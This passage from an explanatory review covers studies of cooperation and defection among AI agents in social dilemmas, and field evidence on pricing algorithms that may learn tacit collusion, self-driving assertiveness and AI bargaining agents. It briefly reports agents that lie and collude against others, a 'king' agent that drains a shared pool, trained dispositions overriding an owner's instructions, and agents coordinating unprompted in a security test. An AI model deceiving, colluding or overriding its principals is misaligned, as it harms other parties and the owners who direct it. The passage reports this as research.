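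Part of the explanation is that a contributor to the public good gets back half its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Its example also has less influence in the larger group, where it is one of 63 opponents each other player sees rather than one of three. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which then do very well.

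This may also be why aggression did poorly in pairs while selfishness won in large groups. Retaliation in a pair hurts only the opponent that defected, but in an anonymous group it also hurts cooperators, who may retaliate in turn. The two experiments can be compared only loosely because they used different models and prompts, but the groups of 4 and 64 used the same ones.

The same instruction produced quite different strategies from different models. Across all possible histories of a short four-player public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Yet Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than the others' to open with cooperation, and groups made up entirely of them kept welfare fairly high. Groups of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. In the common pool game, Gemini's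 advantage disappeared as groups grew. Even a group of 64 of its collective agents reached only half of the possible welfare.

A selfish agent doesn't always do harm. In the collective risk game, only half the group needs to contribute. Any further contributions are wasted, and collective agents tend to contribute too much. A selfish agent that joins such a group earns 1 more per round without reducing anyone else's payoff, until enough others follow that contributions fall below the half-group threshold.

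These simulated users care only about results and can switch freely. Real users may stay with a familiar product, and their agents may be able to communicate or learn who defected.

### Defectors, liars and kings

Agents can learn from gossip who defected. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had self-interested agents play a game in which a donor can accept a loss to give a recipient a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't help its donor in return, but it can post a public message about what the donor did. Roles alternate, so a donor with a good reputation can expect help in the next round. As in the reputation model described earlier, patient agents can therefore sustain donations, as long as the game has no known end.

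With gossip, the donation rate rose from 0% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, from 36% to 99% for GPT-4o mini, and from 8% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the agents knew which round would be the last, models built for reasoning mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as theory predicts for self-interested players.

The researchers first attacked these groups by adding an agent that always defected and posted nothing. The others donated to it less and less as they encountered it and read about it. The researchers then added two colluding liars, which always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents earned more than the liars. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking the public messages against their own experience.

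The honest agents earned more than the liars, but they might have earned even more in a group without liars, because false accusations can deprive honest agents of donations. Comparing their earnings with those of an entirely honest group would measure that loss.

An agent with more power than the others may not need to lie. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) has four copies of a model share a pool of $120. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to the original $120, so the group can take half of a full pool every round without depleting it. In one version, three agents can take up to $30 each. The fourth, the king, then sees what they took and can take everything that remains.

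Among equals, GPT-5 kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in all five runs, but when one agent was king and could take everything, the pool collapsed every time, after about four rounds on average. Of the six models in the main comparison, only GPT-4o preserved the pool in every run with a king. An agent's behavior among equals is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave as king.

But GPT-5's kings didn't profit from their position. All four players together earned about 185 over the game, while a single GPT-5 agent earned about 231 when no player had special power. Even a king that collected the entire 185 would have earned more as an equal. Borah's results show that a powerful agent can ruin a group, but in cases like this one the agent also leaves itself worse off, which looks more like poor planning than successful exploitation.

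### Agents that give too much away

Cooperative agents can also be harmed without being attacked. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) placed five small language models in a simulation where generating text used energy, and larger models used more. Agents gained energy by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out shut down until another donated some. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy in one condition and the group's total in the other.

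When the agents had individual goals, none of them donated. The three smaller agents lasted all 30 rounds in every run, and the two larger ones always ran out. With a shared goal, the smaller agents kept reviving the larger ones. One smaller agent, Gemma4-E4B, donated on 29% of its turns and shut down in two of the five runs, and another, Qwen3.5-4B, shut down in one run.

The donations achieved little. The larger agents earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units of energy from jobs for each unit they spent. The five agents' active rounds totalled about 112 per run with the shared goal and 109 with individual goals. Multiplying the reported averages suggests that the group also earned roughly a fifth less energy from jobs with the shared goal, although its aim was to maximise the total. An agent with w = 1 and good judgement would have let the larger agents stay off, so the smaller agents' losses came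 at least partly from misjudging what would help the group.

When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agents shut down and none donated, so the agents seem to have used donations to rescue those at risk of shutting down. The researchers also let agents spend a small amount of energy to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times in total, and only when agents had individual goals.

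Agents sometimes asked for donations even when they were competing. But all five agents in a run had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether a self-interested agent could live off cooperative ones, as the recipient does in the Samaritan's dilemma. The shutdown rates are also very uncertain because each condition had only five runs.

### One persuasive agent among four

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can spread its stance by talking. Two teams of five play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count for 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

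The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, produce arguments for cooperation in 10,000 simulated games. They kept the examples in which it cooperated on principle, whatever the other team had done, and used them to train Qwen3-14B. When they placed the trained agent among four ordinary copies of Qwen3-14B, in stories it hadn't seen in training, cooperation rose from 24.8% to 62.2%.

Two comparisons help explain the rise. In one, the trained agents could announce their votes but not argue for them. In the other, the researchers trained agents on general reasoning problems instead.

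| Trained agents in a team of five | Trained to argue for cooperation | Same agents, without arguments | Trained on general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | not applicable | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 35% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 29% |

Hsing and colleagues conclude that persuasion drives the effect. The table supports this, but less clearly for a single agent than the headline figure suggests. With one agent trained on general reasoning, the rate still rose from 25% to 41%, so up to 16 of the 37 points may be unrelated to arguments for cooperation. The gap between persuasion training and general-reasoning training is much wider with three or four trained agents.

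The results without arguments are also odd, because these teams cooperated only half the time even though three agents are a majority of the team and could win the vote without persuading anyone. Either the silenced agents often voted to defect, which would mean that silencing them changed their own choices as well as their influence, or the figure includes an opposing team that rarely cooperated.

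The effect of one trained agent varied with the story. In a separate set of runs, cooperation rose from 38% to 80% in a story about allocating computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war. In teams of ten, one trained agent raised cooperation to at least 98% in both stories, perhaps because the teammates it persuaded then persuaded others.

When the researchers replaced the trained persuader with an ordinary agent in teams that had settled into cooperation, the cooperation rate fell from 93% to 64%, still far above the original 25%. However, the remaining agents could see the outcome of the previous round, so they may have been responding to recent cooperation rather than acting on a stance they had adopted.

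Persuasion can also spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained an agent on arguments for defecting and placed it among ordinary copies of another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. Among copies of the same model, an agent trained to argue for cooperation had raised it to 97%. They don't report results for teams with both kinds of persuader, which would show which one has more influence.

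A team that listens to a cooperative persuader may also become easier to exploit. The training examples left out reasoning based on retaliation, and the researchers judged success by the two teams' combined score. Against a team that always defects, a team would lose 150 points over the game by always cooperating and 75 by always defecting, so a persuader that ignored the other team's conduct could double its own team's losses.

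### From team votes to private trades

Hsing and colleagues also tested the trained agents, without further training, in a simulation where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Agents meet in pairs, agree on trades and can then break the agreement. The researchers instructed every agent to exploit others. A population of trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents, and 85% of the trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% of the untrained ones.

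These figures compare a fully trained population with a fully untrained one, so they show that the trained disposition carried over to a new game, but not that a few trained agents changed how the rest behaved. They also show that training can override an owner's instructions, since an owner who wanted an exploitative trader would not have got one. This is reassuring for the agent's trading partners, but it means that owners may not be able to change a trained stance with a prompt.

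Mixed populations are a better test of influence. In these populations, the untrained agents had neutral instructions, and the table includes only trades between two untrained agents.

| Share of trained agents | Completed trades, whole run | Completed trades, rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 18% |
| 20% | 35% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 38% | 55% |

Trained agents traded well with everyone they met, but they had little effect on how the other agents treated one another until they made up about half the population. In private trading, an agent has to win over its partners one at a time, while failed trades elsewhere make other agents more pessimistic. A speech in a team meeting, by contrast, reaches every member before the vote.

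### Alliances between rivals

Agents can also cooperate to win. In one strategy game, players race to complete secret objectives and can negotiate in private, but nothing enforces their deals. Alliances form while players' interests coincide and break up when they diverge. Researchers ran more than 1,100 games, including some with human players. They raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7% by changing the prompts that governed how agents negotiated.

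Better negotiation therefore helped the agents that used it. But the comparison is between two ways of negotiating, so it doesn't show how the agents would have done without negotiation. A higher win rate also doesn't mean that alliances benefit the group, since when one player wins, the others lose.

The human players bargained harder than the language models, accepting deals without a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the models. The humans were also significantly less reliable partners.

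### How people treat cooperative machines

In experiments published in 2021, Karpus and co-authors found that people exploited cooperative machines more readily than cooperative people. Fear of being cheated can't easily explain this, because participants expected machines to be about as cooperative as people. A later comparison by Karpus and others found the difference in the United States but not in Japan, so it isn't universal.

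Similarly, in the experiment with German students described earlier, a program's fairness made no difference when people knew they were playing a computer. An agent that always cooperates may therefore fare worse once people know it is a program, which would give its owner more reason to choose a conditional stance such as tit for tat.

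## Evidence from deployed pricing, driving and agent systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from settings in which researchers chose the payoffs, the opponents and the number of rounds. Field data can show whether behaviour seen in simulations, such as sellers learning to keep prices high, also appears when mistakes lose real money. They can also show how long that behaviour takes to develop and who pays for it, and reveal behaviour that nobody planned. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a security test that July had coordinated with one another without being asked to.

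But outsiders can seldom see inside a deployed system. In a simulation, the cooperation weight w is a number in the program. Companies that sell pricing software say little about how it works, so an observer has to infer its stance from its behaviour, and different stances can produce the same behaviour. High prices can come from concern for a rival or fear of a price war, and in a real market they may instead come from good forecasts of demand. To separate these explanations, researchers need situations where they would lead to different behaviour, such as a market where the seller has no rivals.

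### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Regulators introduced the rule partly because they worried about tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any explicit agreement. But the rule also lets stations use pricing software to track every rival's prices. According to trade publications, software that learns from past results became widely available to German stations in 2017.

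Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. No public record lists the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred it:

1. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded when a rival changed its own price.
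2. For each of these measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply.
3. They classed the station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was arriving.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station with a skilled manager might adopt sooner and also earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore based their estimate on differences between brands. If a large share of a brand's stations had adopted, its headquarters had probably supported adoption with money or training, and that support has little to do with the manager of any one station. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin (its retail price minus the wholesale price) by 0.8 cents per litre,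 or about 9%.

The effect depended on who else was in the same postcode.

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

Where both stations adopted the pricing software, prices rose by an average of 4 cents per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Stations without local rivals charged lower peak prices after adopting it, so the software may have helped some of their customers.

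If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand or wholesale prices better, stations without rivals should have gained too. In the market with slightly different products described earlier, one agent with w = 1/3 raises the average price by nearly 6%, and two raise it by 12.5%. So if the software had a fixed positive concern for rivals, a single adopter should have produced almost half of the increase. Margins rose only when both stations adopted, which looks more like reciprocity.

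The stations' behaviour also suggests this. When both had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. When a rival can respond within hours, the threat of such cuts can keep prices high unless owners are extremely impatient.

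Margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs had to learn not to undercut each other, as Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers did.

### Doubts about the petrol study

All of these results depend on correctly identifying which stations were adopters. A new manager or pricing policy could also change two of the measures within a month. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version of the study, which dropped the size of price changes as a measure and added stations' responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. In that version, the share of stations classed as adopters fell to about 20%, and the estimated effect of adoption on margins rose to about 15%.

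An estimate of this kind can be too high if the test misses some adopters. Suppose a brand's support leads 40 of its 100 stations to adopt, and each of them gains 1 cent per litre, so the brand's average margin rises by 0.4 cents. If the test detects only 20 of the adopters, dividing 0.4 by the detected share of 20% gives a gain of 2 cents per adopter, twice the true figure.

Adopters are defined partly by how quickly they respond to rivals, so their quick response to price cuts isn't surprising. The definition doesn't explain why they don't also respond faster to price increases, or why their margins go up.

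Comparing brands would be misleading if headquarters introduced a new pricing policy along with the software. Because the software needs broadband, Assad and colleagues checked their result by using the quality of local broadband in place of the brand's behaviour. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

In Assad's 2020 working paper, margins in two-station markets rose by an estimated 28% when both stations adopted. A year later the estimate was 38%. The version that Clark and Ershov summarise includes three-station markets and puts the increase at almost 40% where every station adopted. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, rated an early version only "weak positive" evidence. But the main pattern remains in Assad and colleagues' published version (2024), where margins in markets with two or three stations still rise only if every station adopts.

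The year's delay is harder to interpret. Most adopters switched in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, which leaves only about six months of higher margins to study in a typical market. The programs may have been learning, but the rise could also have come from a software update or from owners gradually ceasing to override the recommended prices.

The data also don't show which program each station used. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose software German stations widely adopted. If two rivals bought the same program, its supplier could have designed it in a way that softened competition between its customers. If they bought different ones, the programs probably had to learn through interaction not to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which software. They say they know of no direct evidence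 of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online retail, found that a single seller's program can be enough to raise prices. It examines "resetting" strategies, which return to a high price after a period of undercutting to get competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting such a strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. The resulting price cycles were rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller with a repricing tool.

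### The law on shared pricing software

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. According to Clark and Ershov, companies that independently adopt pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if their programs learned to keep prices high, because the companies never communicated. Most of what the German stations appear to have done would therefore be legal if they chose their software independently.

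Sharing data through a supplier is riskier. Fisher (2025) explains that competitors can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition, by giving sensitive price information to the same intermediary. The risk is greater if the information is detailed, isn't public, identifies individual companies or concerns future prices. In lawsuits over rents, hotel rooms and health insurance payments, plaintiffs allege that competitors fed private data to a shared pricing program and accepted the prices it recommended.

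The best-known case is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes a RealPage executive on the software's role in a 14.5% rise in Nashville's rents: "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." The company settled with federal prosecutors in November 2025 (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*).

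According to PYMNTS, RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to help set rents or train its software on active leases. It must also remove features that prevent price reductions and accept a court-appointed monitor. According to a Department of Justice document, it also must not facilitate discussions among landlords about pricing strategies based on nonpublic data. MLex reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026 in *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, but called it preliminary in the summary.

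Some landlords settled separately. A judge gave final approval to Greystar's settlement in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reported a final judgment involving another landlord, LivCor, on 1 July.

RealPage settled the federal case against it, so the case ended without a ruling on whether its software broke the law. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft expects landlords to carry on mostly as before.

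The settlement mainly restricts the information that RealPage's software can use. A program that uses only public prices could still learn to match every price cut, as the German stations' programs seem to have done. The settlement's ban on features that prevent price reductions comes closer to regulating the software's stance.

Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could also test programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. The results would depend on the simulated rival. In Eschenbaum and colleagues' work, sellers colluded with their training partners but not with unfamiliar rivals, so a program could pass a test against an unfamiliar rival and still collude with the one it regularly competes with.

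### Estimating a driver's stance

Researchers can't look up a driver's profit and loss, but they can see whether a driver makes room for someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated the angle of drivers' social value orientation from recordings of 92 merges on a US highway. Their method has three steps:

1. Learn from the recordings what drivers generally value, which may include making progress, comfort and keeping a distance from other cars.
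2. For each of a range of angles, predict how a driver with that angle would move if all the drivers were in a Nash equilibrium.
3. Compare the predictions with the driver's actual path, treat the angles that fit best as the most likely, and update the estimate as the merge continues.

The table gives the error in predicting the cars' positions, relative to a simple model in which each driver expects the others to just stay in their lanes.

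| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Drivers expect others to keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Drivers respond to each other and are self-interested | 0.947 |
| Same, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Same, with an angle that changes during the merge | 0.753 |

The 25% improvement that Schwarting and colleagues report compares the last row with the first. Part of that gain comes from letting the drivers respond to each other. Estimating the angle reduces the error by about 20% compared with the model in which drivers respond to each other but are self-interested. These are squared errors, so the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions shrinks by less, about 13% relative to the simple model.

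Merging drivers tended to be more competitive than those already in the lane, but the estimate for a single driver could change within seconds. In one merge, a driver already in the lane seemed self-interested while leaving no gap, prosocial while dropping back, and self-interested again once the other car was in. A person's concern for strangers probably doesn't change that fast, so the estimate may partly reflect what the driver needs to do at that moment, such as slowing down to avoid a collision. It can still be useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence of a lasting stance.

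The method also works only when drivers affect each other. In a simulated merge, the researchers gave a car an angle of 80 degrees, which corresponds to a w of about 5.7. The estimate approached the true value only while the two cars were competing for space, and it drifted away afterwards.

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could use these estimates to decide when another driver will let it in. The user could choose the car's own angle, or the car could adjust it to the situation and become more competitive during a merge. They tested such cars only in simulation.

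### Assertiveness in cars on the road

Tesla already lets drivers choose how assertively Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, behaves. Release notes quoted by The Autopian describe a range of speed profiles. Sloth drives more slowly than Chill and chooses lanes more conservatively, while Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often. According to the notes, "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed."

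The notes don't include the weight a profile gives to other road users, and observers may not be able to infer it from the car's behaviour, because doubling the weight on passengers' time leads to the same choices as halving the weight on everyone else's interests.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, said it was seeking information from Tesla about the company's Mad Max driving mode and that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation of 2.9 million Tesla vehicles over traffic violations by Full Self-Driving.

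NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under a federal reporting order and 4 media reports. For each incident, the agency asked Tesla to list the software version and whether the owner bought or subscribed to the system, but not the speed profile. It also requested vehicle logs and videos, which might show the speed profile. Tesla obtained two extensions, the second until 9 March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic* (2026).

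Two US senators also disputed Tesla's safety claims in June 2026. They objected that the company compares its new vehicles with the entire US fleet and relies on incomplete crash data (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, made its whole fleet more assertive instead of offering a choice. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, as saying the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he calls necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of it, and police in nearby San Bruno stopped another after an illegal U-turn.

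Greater assertiveness can be compatible with concern for others. Ludwick says that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. For example, a car that waits behind a stopped delivery truck also delays everyone behind it, and Waymos now cross a double yellow line to get around the truck. Some of the changes may benefit other drivers, but changes such as pulling away close to a pedestrian could benefit the passenger while putting someone else at risk.

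None of these company and regulator statements separates crashes by speed profile or driving style. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do, but that figure combines the cautious and assertive periods. Comparing software versions on the same streets would be more informative.

Measuring how Tesla's driving profiles affect crash rates would take more than comparing the rates by profile, because people who choose Mad Max may be riskier drivers or may use it mainly on fast roads. A fairer test would assign profiles at random to the same drivers on similar routes.

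### Agents that bargain for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran in December 2025, in which its Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings. Claude first interviewed each of the 69 participants about what they wanted to trade, their prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and bargained without consulting anyone. In the market whose results were binding, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants exchanged the goods.

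Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The participants didn't know which version was real until the end.

The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku, and of asking for aggressive negotiation.

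| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Completed deals per person | 2.07 more | not reported |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 points higher (not significant) | 5.2 points higher (not significant) |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | About $1 higher, allowing for asking prices (not significant) |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | $0.56 higher (not significant) |

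The price differences are large for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These differences move money from one participant to another, whereas the additional deals could benefit both sides.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The estimates are imprecise, so the evidence that instructions matter little is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The reported p-value for aggressive buyers, 0.778, implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3 less to $4.50 more per item, so the trial can't rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers as much as having Opus did.

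Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, which Claude later classified as aggressive or not. People who asked for hard bargaining may therefore have differed from the others in what they wanted or what they were selling. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

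The traders in the trial were colleagues in a friendly setting, and some of them asked their agents to be nice. Agents working for competing companies might face more attempts at exploitation, and their instructions could matter more. All of Haiku's deals also took place in the markets that didn't count, so nobody was bound by them.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. An owner may therefore need to compare prices across many similar deals to tell whether an agent is giving too much away.
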